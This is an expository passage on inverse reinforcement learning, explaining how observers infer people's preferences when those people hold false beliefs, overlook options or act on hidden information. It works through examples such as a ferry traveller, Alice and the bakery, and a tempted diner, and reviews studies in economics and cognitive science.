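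All these demonstrators were simulated, and the observer always knew what they believed at the start. Giles and Chan leave open whether real people learn as their model describes. For an observer that cannot model learning, their results support letting people practise before recording them, as is commonly done, because the early demonstrations misled the observer most and its inferences improved as the learner settled down.

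People correct a false belief through practice only if they test it, and some false beliefs discourage testing. A traveller who thinks the ferry runs one day in twenty, and values the crossing at 3.23, would set out for it on only about one day in eighteen. A traveller who is sure it never runs may not go to the harbour at all.

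## What the demonstrator does not notice, know or have available

The traveller was wrong about how often the ferry runs. Premise 4, that the observer knows the environment as the demonstrator sees it, can also fail without such a mistake. When people plan, they overlook things they would recognise at once if someone pointed them out. They may not know that a shop has closed early, or they may know something that the recording missed. They also often choose from fewer options than an observer supposes.

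### Planning with a simplified picture

Nobody planning a drive across town thinks about every parked car on the way. A construal is the simplified picture of a task that a person actually plans with. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe it as a set of causes and effects that the person takes into account. Someone dragging a coffee table across a living room may think about how the table moves but leave out the couch behind them. Their plan works in their head, but in the real room they back into the couch. The value of a construal *c* therefore depends on how its plan turns out in reality:

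value of *c* = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who considers only what is in *c*, U(π_c) is the reward that plan earns in the real environment, and |c| is the number of causes and effects in the construal. Each cause or effect takes one unit of mental effort to consider. If each step of a walk also takes one unit of effort, an obstacle is worth thinking about when overlooking it would add four steps, but not when it stands in a corner that no sensible route passes.

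Ho and colleagues tested this model on people finding their way through mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the model. Another experiment used obstacles that mattered for the plan but lay far from the best path. The model also predicted the answers of the 78 people in that experiment, who had to remember which of two places had held an obstacle.

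To check whether people simply remember what they look at or walk past, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow an earlier participant's path. The model still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for these two groups' answers. Memory is an indirect measure of what someone was thinking, but the results were similar when people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it while they planned.

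The original mazes were fully visible, so the participants had all the information they needed. An observer who assumes that a person took an obstacle into account because they could see it will often be wrong.

Someone who simplified perfectly would lose at most one unit of reward for each detail they left out, because they could always have considered every detail, and each one subtracts only one unit from a construal's value. But people also have habits of attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, suggest that a driver from North Dakota may always look out for ice, while one from southern California may overlook it even when it matters. They add a term H(*c*) for such habits, so the probability of a construal *c* is proportional to exp(value of *c* + H(*c*)).

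They then tested whether ordinary IRL could describe a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. In the grid, the reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car, and ice made the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. They gave the IRL model 100 drives and all these rewards, and let it fit the driving by adding a bonus for ice and adjusting the noise and the discount factor. Even the best fit drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the best fit largely avoided one of them.

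Such a poor fit is useful because it shows the observer that something is wrong with the model. The observer could detect the problem because it could change the reward in only a few ways. With a separate reward for every situation and action, it could have matched the driver's average behaviour exactly, as the log-policy reward does, and would have had no sign of the problem.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried to infer the habits themselves, for 1,000 simulated drivers whose rewards they knew. They recovered habits about ice and cones well, but habits about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that almost any driver will attend to one in the way, so drivers with different habits behave alike. In traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, about 12 minutes of simulated driving were enough to recover three other habits. The researchers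 have not yet tried the method on human drivers, or on drivers whose rewards are unknown.

### Alice and the unlocked building

An observer who knows neither the demonstrator's reward nor their construal of the situation has to infer both. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who wants coffee. She would much rather go to a family-run bakery than to a fast-food chain where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the chain. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the chain.

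Rane and colleagues' observer considers pairs, each made up of a reward function R and a transition function T̃ that the demonstrator might be planning with:

P(R, T̃ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

This is Bayesian IRL with a second unknown. Suppose we watch Alice in three neighbourhoods. In the first, the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes there. In the other two, she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, and she goes to the chain. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both, she picks the one she likes less 5 per cent of the time. The table starts from equal probabilities for the four explanations.

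| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three choices | Probability of this explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 90.7% |
| Chain | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 4.3% |
| Chain | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 | 4.8% |

The observer is now 91 per cent sure that Alice prefers the bakery. An observer who considers only the two rows where she knows about the buildings would be 95 per cent sure that she prefers the chain. The first observer would still favour the bakery if it started by giving ignorance only a 5 per cent chance, independently of what she prefers.

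This result depends on the visit to the bakery. Without it, the probability that Alice prefers the bakery would be only 35 per cent, because someone who sees no way into the courtyard goes to the chain whichever they prefer.

Rane and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated demonstrators in three grids. Each grid had a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blocks. Some blocks had notches, pale squares that the demonstrators could walk through, like the unlocked buildings. The demonstrators preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, which made four scenarios. In the hardest scenario, the demonstrator preferred pink but did not understand notches, so they reached the pink goal in one grid and settled for yellow in the other two. An observer that inferred only the reward assigned a high probability to this demonstrator preferring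 yellow. An observer that inferred the reward and construal together identified the preference correctly. When the demonstrator understood notches, the two observers did about equally well.

The researchers then showed 100 people replays of the same paths and asked whether each walker had realised they could walk through notches, and whether that walker preferred pink to yellow.

| Demonstrator | Judges who got the preference right |
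|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

Most judges were therefore not misled by the majority of choices, although 30 of the 100 were. Across the four scenarios, the judges' answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with the reward-only model's. Rane and colleagues report that only the first correlation is statistically significant. With four data points, however, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The reward-only model's failure in the hardest scenario is better evidence against it.

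The judges were also told that some walkers might not be paying attention to notches, and that everyone would go to their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they are given it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The joint model had even more help, because the researchers wrote the two possible construals into it by hand. They acknowledge that this would be clearly insufficient in real settings, where someone might overlook countless more features. For example, if a family never applies for financial support, an observer can consider that they may not have heard of it only if its model includes that possibility.

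Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in an essay on IRL with misspecified models, show how much it can matter when a model leaves out an explanation for someone's behavior. They simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last possible day. One model assumed that the person chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring enough about the task to do it. When the person finally did the task, that probability returned to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model allowed for the possibility that the person gave too much weight to the immediate present, and it never assigned a high probability to the person not caring enough.

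### What the record leaves out

The observer may also lack information that the demonstrator had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the data set does not record blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. Under the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1, the inferred reward for B would be higher than for A by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. A planner using that reward would give B to everyone, which is the wrong treatment for a quarter of the patients.

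Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors chose well, and estimate how much unrecorded information would be needed to explain their choices. They first fit one reward function to the recorded data for all patients. They then hold it fixed and look for the smallest adjustment to each patient's rewards that would make the doctors' choices nearly optimal. Larger adjustments suggest that more information is missing from the records.

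In a simulated navigation task where the expert chose left or right based on one hidden fact, the average adjustment was 1.2. It was 1.1 when the same fact determined two such choices, and 2.7 when each choice depended on a separate fact. The researchers also applied the method to hospital records of patients treated for low blood pressure in intensive care.

| What the observer sees | Average adjustment | Treatments predicted without adjustments | Treatments predicted with adjustments |
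|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 13.7 | 55% | 90% |
| Time and some uninformative measurements | 13.6 | 55% | 91% |
| All recorded measurements | 5.6 | 63% | 89% |

The first column of numbers is the most informative because it shows that the adjustments shrank when the observer received useful measurements but not when it received useless ones, as expected if the adjustments reflect missing information. The better predictions in the last column are less surprising, because the method fits a separate adjustment to each patient's own treatments. The method cannot distinguish missing information from mistakes or disagreements among doctors, because it assumes that the doctors chose well. Benac and colleagues say that this assumption suits people who trust the doctors more than the data collection.

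Hidden information can also cause a system that only copies an expert to fail. Researchers have used drones to film motorway traffic from above, but the footage does not show the tail lights that drivers respond to. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a simplified example in which the right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light of the car in front. The driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. Whatever the traffic, the light is on half the time, so the footage shows the driver accelerating half the time. A system that copies this behaviour perfectly accelerates at random and earns only 0.5 on average.

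IRL doesn't help here, because the softmax rule treats actions chosen equally often as equally valuable. An observer that doesn't know about the light would infer that the driver does not care whether to accelerate, even though the driver has a clear preference every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove when copying is guaranteed to work, given a diagram of what causes what. The copying system must observe enough to account for every connection between the expert's action and the reward, other than the effect of the action itself. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not affect which action was better, a copy based on the traffic alone would do as well as the driver. If the light also affected which action was better, the diagram alone would not guarantee this, although knowing the probabilities as well can sometimes make successful copying possible. Someone has to supply the diagram,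 which is an assumption about the environment.

Some causes are hidden from the expert as well. In an example from Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and upcoming events, which the data set omits. The ticket price also depends on operating costs, which fluctuate in ways that the staff do not know about when they set the margin. The recorded action at time *t* is then

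a_t = π(s_t, u_t) + e_t,

where s_t is the recorded situation, u_t is what only the expert knows, and e_t is noise that nobody chose. The noise can also influence the situations that follow. A system that takes the record at face value may therefore learn responses that the staff never made.

Shao and colleagues remove this error by using older records. If noise dies out within *k* steps, records from *k* steps ago are unrelated to the current noise. They look for a policy whose average difference from the recorded actions is zero, whatever those older records contain. This requires an upper limit on how long the noise lasts, and the noise must be added to the expert's choice. The resulting policy gives the best prediction of the expert's choice from the recorded history, but it does not show what the expert knew or wanted.

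Such methods have mostly worked on small problems. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports that earlier ones perform poorly on long tasks with many variables, and proposes two algorithms that combine the causal approach with newer IRL methods.

The missing cause may also lie in the future. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who goes online most days to read course notes. A web service may have a record of the reading but not of the exam or internship it led to. They also imagine someone who does 99 days of dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal, but a slightly wrong idea of how the work leads to it, could easily score lower. A researcher who picks the more accurate model would pick the wrong reward and expect the person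 to keep doing the dull work even after a short cut to the goal appeared.

### What the demonstrator cannot see

Steinhardt and Evans also give examples where the observer knows more than the demonstrator. Someone walks to a café that has closed. An observer that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A third person keeps forgetting their passwords, and an observer that cannot model forgetting may conclude that they like resetting them.

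The person on the way to the café may know how cafés work, and even how often this one closes early, but not whether it has closed early today. A partially observable Markov decision process describes such cases. The person receives clues about the situation instead of seeing it directly, and acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible situation. They update this belief by Bayes' rule whenever a new clue arrives.

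*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) presents a method for inferring an animal's beliefs about a task together with its rewards. The method assumes that the animal acts rationally given its beliefs, which may be mistaken. In the paper's example, an animal looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable clue about whether there is food inside. The animal can press a button to open a box, walk between the boxes, or rest in the middle. Food adds 1 to its reward, pressing the button subtracts 0.3, and each step of walking subtracts 0.2.

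Suppose the animal has just emptied a box, and ignore the coloured lights. If *b* is its current belief that there is food in the box, its belief one step later is

b′ = (1 − d)b + g(1 − b),

where *g* is the probability that food appears and *d* the probability that it disappears. The simulated animal believed that these were 0.2 and 0.1 for the first box, but they were really 0.15 and 0.05.

| Steps since the box was emptied | Animal's belief that there is food | Correct probability |
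|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% |
| 3 | 44% | 37% |

An animal that considers only the immediate result presses the button when its belief exceeds the 0.3 penalty for pressing, so it presses after two steps. An observer who assumes that the animal knows the correct probability would conclude that the penalty is less than 0.27.

Wu and colleagues' method starts with a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs. It works out what the animal probably believed at each moment, adjusts the guess to make the recorded behaviour more likely, and repeats both steps until the guess stops improving. After 5,000 time steps of simulated behaviour, the estimated assumptions, costs and beliefs were all close to the true ones.

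The method still overestimated both how much food the animal expected and how much it disliked pressing the button. These errors offset each other, because expecting more food makes an animal press more often and disliking the button more makes it press less often. A simulated animal with the inferred beliefs and preferences therefore behaved much like the original. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the errors.

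The method also requires a well-controlled setting, in which the observer knows the structure of the task and sees every clue that the animal receives. An experimenter can arrange this in a laboratory, but a phone company that tracks where its customers walk doesn't know what they have read about a café's opening hours.

### The options a person was choosing from

We can infer little about what a person wants from a choice unless we know what else they could have chosen. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer that wrongly believes a person can do something may infer that the person places a high value on not doing it. They also describe a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. It isn't obvious that the pilot was choosing between actions.

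*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive bag in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy bag and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

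The error comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which adds up a term for every option in the choice set (the options the person was choosing from). If the flashy bag is the only option, its probability is 1 whatever the shopper likes, so the robot can learn nothing about their preferences from the purchase. Suppose the robot instead puts both bags in the set, takes the noise scale to be 1, and initially considers it equally likely that the shopper prefers the flashy bag by 2 units or the plain bag by 2 units. After one purchase of the flashy bag, it is 88 per cent sure that the shopper prefers that bag, and after three it is 99.8 per cent sure.

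If a person does something outside the robot's choice set, the robot can detect that the set is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore study cases where the person's choice is in both the robot's set and the person's. They sort these cases by how the two sets differ and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person.

To compare the types of error, they simulated people crossing four 20 by 20 grids that contained lava. The table gives the robot's average regret, which is how much less reward it earned than a robot that drew its inferences from the correct choice set. A negative number means the error happened to help.

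| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person did not have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The errors in the top three rows were almost harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues explain part of this with a theorem, which applies when the person would make the same choice from either of two sets and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. If one of these mistakes reduces the robot's reward, the reverse mistake increases it by the same amount, so the expected regret is zero. A particular mistake can still do harm. There is also little reason to expect the two mistakes to be equally likely in practice, since an observer who overestimates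 what people notice will keep making the same kind of error.

The last row is much worse, although its average depends on a few extreme cases. Median regret was zero for every type of error, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of the last row's total. These extreme cases arise when the person picks the least bad of several bad options but the robot's set contains only better alternatives, so the robot concludes that the person chose the worst option available.

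Suppose someone loses 1 unit for each square of lava they cross. They can take a path with five squares of lava or one with six, and they take the one with five. The robot starts by giving equal probability to the person gaining 1 unit per square, losing 1 unit per square, or not caring about lava. With a noise scale of 1, the robot's conclusion depends on which paths it assumes the person had.

| Lava squares on the paths in the robot's set | Likes lava | Does not care | Dislikes lava |
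|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 (correct) | 18% | 33% | 49% |
| 0, 1, 5 and 6 | 51% | 48% | 1% |
| 0, 1 and 5 | 74% | 25% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the robot nearly rules out the truth and favours its opposite. Including the path with six squares makes the robot less sure that the person likes lava, since someone who liked it would probably have taken that path, but the robot still nearly rules out the truth.

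Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, because the worst errors occur when the robot's set also leaves some out. Their averages support this, but the advice would not have helped with the peanuts, where the mistake was to add a bag that the shopper had never noticed. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot's set included one more path, which avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. This addition alone produced a regret of 0.67, about three times the average for errors of this type.

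Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the randomly generated choice sets behind the averages don't realistically model what people overlook. They propose that a robot could look for choices that seem implausible given its choice set, and ask the person which options they really had. The shopper could easily say that they hadn't seen the other bag.

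## Separating what people believe from what they want

An observer who knows either what someone wants or what they believe can infer the other from their behaviour. The two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues uses known wants to learn beliefs. When the observer knows neither, the natural approach is to infer both together. This worked in the example of Alice and the bakery, but that observer had only two preferences and two beliefs to choose from.

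### More unknowns than data

Rawat and Rust show by counting why joint inference is hard in general. With *n* situations and *k* actions, a policy consists of n(k − 1) independent numbers. To explain it, the observer needs the discount factor, the rewards and the transition function that the person believes in, which together make

1 + n(k − 1) + n²k

unknowns. The middle term assumes that the observer already knows the reward of one anchor action in each situation. The last term counts the beliefs, since for every situation and action the person has some idea of how likely each next situation is.

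| | Numbers in the policy | Unknown rewards | Believed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and park, 2 actions | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Grid of 100 cells, 4 moves | 300 | 300 | 40,000 |

The believed probabilities for each action add up to 1, so some of them follow from the others, but that still leaves 39,600 independent probabilities in the grid.

The traveller's record gives only one number, which isn't enough to determine both the reward for the crossing and the traveller's believed chance that the ferry runs. The road's reward is still 3. If being stranded is worth 0, the reward for the crossing is 1.614 divided by the believed chance, and every pair of values that satisfies this equation fits the record equally well.

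| Believed chance that the ferry runs | Reward for the crossing | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.61 | Road |
| 80% | 2.02 | Road |
| 50% | 3.23 | Ferry |
| 25% | 6.45 | Ferry |

A Bayesian observer would spread its posterior along this curve, and its prior would determine where most of the probability went. Suppose the observer initially treats every belief from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and, independently, every reward for the crossing from 0 to some maximum M. After an unlimited record, the probability that the traveller prefers the ferry is ln(M/3) / ln(M/1.614). This is 66 per cent with M = 10 and 45 per cent with M = 5, so the observer's choice of M can reverse its best guess about the traveller's preference.

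Economists face the same problem in laboratory experiments. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski considers a selfish proposer, who maximises their own expected payoff, and a fair-minded one, who maximises the expected product of the two payoffs. Each holds one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer. With $12 to divide, the two proposers would offer the following amounts under each belief.

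| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for everything | $6 | $8 |

The selfish proposer in the last row, for example, keeps 12 − *c* dollars with probability *c*/12, so the expected payoff, (12 − *c*)*c*/12, is largest when *c* is 6. Four of the six types offer an even split, so that offer does not show whether the proposer cares about fairness.

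### A diner who may be tempted or mistaken

These examples put no limits on how beliefs and wants may combine. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred the two jointly, using a specific model of how people go wrong. Their simulated diner walks around a small grid with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The diner follows the softmax rule, but may be wrong about which places are open and may overweight the immediate future. A reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience.

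This rule, called hyperbolic discounting, can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose a donut is worth 6 and a café meal 10, the donut shop is three steps away and the café five, and *k* is 1 (all invented numbers). At the start, the donut counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal as 10/6 = 1.67, so the diner sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts as 6 and the meal, still two steps away, as 3.33, so the diner goes in. Evans and colleagues call a diner naive if they don't foresee this change of plan. A sophisticated diner foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

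The observer starts with uniform priors over the diner's utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise. It also considers whether the diner discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and then computes a joint posterior over all of these. When a diner with accurate beliefs walks towards the café but turns into the donut shop on the way, the observer concludes that the diner is either very erratic or naive. If the diner is naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, because they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts on the way.

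In one example, the observer sees the diner make three trips, eating donuts on two and taking the long way round to the café on the other. The model with temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. Under a model without temptation, the diner appears to prefer donuts, and the café trip has to be treated as noise. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the observer initially considers very erratic behaviour less likely.

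That result concerns temptation. False beliefs matter more when the noodle shop on the long route is closed. A diner who takes that route may have been avoiding the donuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. In the posterior, the utility the observer infers depends on what the diner believed. If the diner was confident that the shop was open, the best explanation for the route is that they like noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, the observer learns nothing from the route about how much they like noodles. As with the traveller, a range of combinations of belief and preference could explain the choice.

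Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either the naive or the sophisticated path. They knew that the diner had accurate beliefs, and had already seen two trips that suggested the diner liked the café. They then rated four explanations for the path on a scale from 1 to 3. People who saw the naive path gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the diner gave in to temptation, while those who saw the sophisticated path gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the diner avoided it. Wanting variety, enjoying a long walk and simply preferring donuts scored lower.

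The second experiment left out the earlier trips and no longer told people what the diner knew. Thirty-one people explained the naive path in their own words, and 40 explained the sophisticated path with the noodle shop closed. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched the model's variables. For both paths, people and the model had the same top three explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. The model ranks temptation lower because that explanation requires the utilities to fall within a narrow range.

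In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and judged which place the diner preferred. Fifty-four per cent chose the café, close to the model's 59 per cent. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and give a 95 per cent margin of error of 7 points, but if each person gave one answer, the margin is about 14 points, which makes the result compatible with an even split. It is still evidence that people don't simply count choices, because then most would have said donuts.

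These experiments test whether the model agrees with people, who may also be wrong about the diner. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a standard other than human judgement. Their model also relies on a short list of possible errors and a prior over them. A longer list would allow more explanations of the same behaviour, and according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour cannot supply this kind of assumption.

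### Assuming that beliefs are accurate

The most common way to separate beliefs from rewards is to assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. The observer can then estimate the transition function from what actually happened and attribute it to the person, which removes the largest term from Rawat and Rust's count of unknowns. If the observer also knows the discount factor and the anchor rewards, it has n(k − 1) unknown rewards and n(k − 1) numbers to determine them. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that an observer can even identify the discount factor from choices, given rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards.

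Manski considers rational expectations "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule. To know the true probabilities, people would have to solve the same statistical problems that economists struggle with. Students deciding whether to go to college need to know how much it will raise their pay, and labour economists have argued about that for decades despite having far more data. Economists also disagree about what students believe. One study assumed that students expect the average income of an earlier cohort who chose the same major. Another assumed that they know the true process that generates lifetime incomes for people of their sex, ability and military status. A third, which Manski co-wrote, assumed that they judge a college by their own test score and the average score of its students.

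The choice between such assumptions can change what researchers infer about preferences from the same data. Suppose college raises pay a lot for able students and only a little for others, but students do not know this and all expect the average gain. Able students will then be no keener to enrol than the rest. A researcher who assumes that students know their own prospects will think the able ones are ignoring a large gain in income, and may conclude that students do not care about money. Manski proved that this mistake can occur in a simple model of schooling.

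The assumption of rational expectations is more plausible when people have long experience with something that does not change. It fits a commuter's knowledge of familiar roads better than a student's knowledge of careers.

### Tasks whose goal is known

An observer can also start with a task where there is little doubt about what the person wants. Rawat and Rust, for example, consider it reasonable to give a server in professional tennis a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. Where the server chooses to serve can then reveal what they believe about their chances with each option.

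Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used volunteers' records of professional matches, which show whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. They first estimated how often each kind of serve went in and won the point, depending on the score and where the server had aimed before. They then worked out what servers would have to believe about those chances for their choices to make sense, under three assumptions about how far ahead servers plan. Servers who thought only about the present serve would not distinguish between first and second serves as real players do. Servers who planned for the whole game would need beliefs that were far too pessimistic. The assumption that servers try to win the current point usually fit best.

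On that account, the players choose almost optimally given their beliefs, but the beliefs are wrong. Anderson and colleagues calculated that Rafael Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Novak Djokovic and could have won 91.5 per cent with the best strategy given the true chances. The higher figure assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, although he eventually would.

The study shows how much an observer has to assume to infer beliefs, even when the goal is obvious. The model has 324 combinations of score and recent serves, and describing each one separately would have taken 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. The researchers used 44 by assuming that the chances vary in a regular way. The beliefs they inferred also depend on how far ahead they assumed the server plans. They rejected the assumption that servers plan for the whole game, partly because it implied beliefs too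 far from the true chances, so they still relied on those chances as a guide to what players believe.

Researchers also disagree about whether the tennis players make mistakes at all. If the players served as well as possible, they would win equally often with each serve direction, and several earlier studies, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, found that they did. Anderson and colleagues found that the chance of winning the point differed by direction in nine of ten pairings when their analysis allowed previous serves to affect the next one, but in only two when it did not.

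An observer can use a method like this to infer what Nadal believes about Djokovic's backhand. The method helps with an unknown reward only if the person uses the same beliefs in another task where their goal is uncertain.

### Changing the circumstances

Watching someone in a second environment helps to identify their reward if that person knows how both environments work. If their beliefs are unknown, the second environment adds n(k − 1) numbers to the data but up to n²k unknown beliefs. It then helps only if the observer knows how the person's beliefs have changed, or that they have stayed the same.

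Suppose the ferry company starts giving passengers a voucher during the crossing, and the observer knows the voucher is worth 1 to the traveller. The traveller gets it only if the ferry runs, so their expected value of setting out rises by exactly the probability they assign to the ferry running.

| Believed chance that the ferry runs | Ferry trips before the voucher | Ferry trips with the voucher |
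|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 29% |
| 25% | 20% | 24% |

With the voucher, the explanations that fitted the old record equally well predict different behaviour, so the observer can test them without asking the traveller anything. The voucher works like the bets that Köszegi and Rabin used to reveal beliefs. The traveller must know about the voucher and not take it as a sign that the ferry is more or less reliable. The observer must also know the voucher's value on the same scale as the noise in the traveller's choices.

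Variety may help less without such a carefully chosen change. *Data for IRL*, a forum post on what kinds of data would let IRL learn human values, recommends recording people in many contexts. But in one of the post's examples, someone takes a long route because they have never heard of a short cut. Recordings of their other journeys will help only if they know the short cuts there. A reader replying to the post says that two ways to deal with poor planning, learning biases together with values and building in models from psychology, both "seem really hard".

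### Telling the demonstrator how things work

An experimenter can instead fix the demonstrator's beliefs by explaining the environment. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), which studied three language models, versions of Gemma, Muse and Qwen. The models played three games in which a player's own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with an environmental outcome. In one, players drew on a shared resource that could collapse. The partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so the model did not have to guess what the partner would do, and the researchers could use the same rule to calculate the value of each action.

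The researchers fitted two sets of numbers to the choices. The first described preferences as weights on money, inequality and the environment, with the weight on money divided between the player and the partner. The second described imperfect decisions: how consistently the model picked better actions, how much it discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one step ahead, and how often it repeated itself or chose at random. The researchers also instructed each model to adopt 23 different sets of priorities, so that they could compare the inferred preferences with the assigned ones.

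The inferred preferences correlated with the instructed ones at 0.92, 0.89 and 0.87 in the three games. The method clearly separated extreme priorities. On a scale from 0 to 1, average inferred altruism was 0.05 for models told to care only about their own earnings and 0.93 for those told to care only about the partner's. The method did much worse with finer differences. Instructed weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on money led to estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Instructions to care only about the environment produced an average weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

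Fitting both sets of numbers together predicted new choices better than assuming that a model followed its instructions or planned perfectly. Parameters learned in one game usually predicted the chosen action in another at least as accurately as assuming perfect play on the instructed priorities. This is good evidence that the fitted model captures something stable, but weaker evidence that the preferences are right, because a preference and a planning error can offset each other in several games at once. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between the two. They also warn that with an unfamiliar partner, a model's mistaken expectations could be misread as preferences. The instructions used as the answer key were also themselves statements of what to want.

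### Asking people what they expect

When researchers can't control what people believe, they can ask them. Manski argues that economists should explain choices under uncertainty by combining data on choices with the probabilities people report, instead of using choices alone. Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people how likely they are to lose their job, become a victim of crime or die by a certain age, and what they expect to happen to their income and the stock market. Researchers can use the answers to test an assumption about beliefs, such as rational expectations, or to replace it.

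If the traveller says that the ferry has a 50 per cent chance of running, the observer can set the reward for the crossing at 3.23 and conclude that the traveller prefers the ferry. The traveller has stated only a belief, so the observer is still inferring the preference from behaviour. This may suit someone who could not say how much they like the crossing but could estimate how often it will be cancelled.

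The inference depends on the traveller answering sincerely and acting on the number they give. People may also have only a vague idea of a probability, in which case Manski suggests asking for a range. If the traveller says "between 40 and 60 per cent", the reward for the crossing lies between 2.69 and 4.03. The road's reward of 3 falls within that range, so the observer still doesn't know which route the traveller prefers.

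Nobody could ask about all 40,000 probabilities in the grid, so the observer has to know which beliefs matter. The person who never noticed the bike lane would not mention bicycles unless asked about them, and being asked might change what they believe. The answers also describe only present beliefs. Manski notes that to predict what people will do after a change, a researcher may need to know how they would form expectations in the new circumstances.

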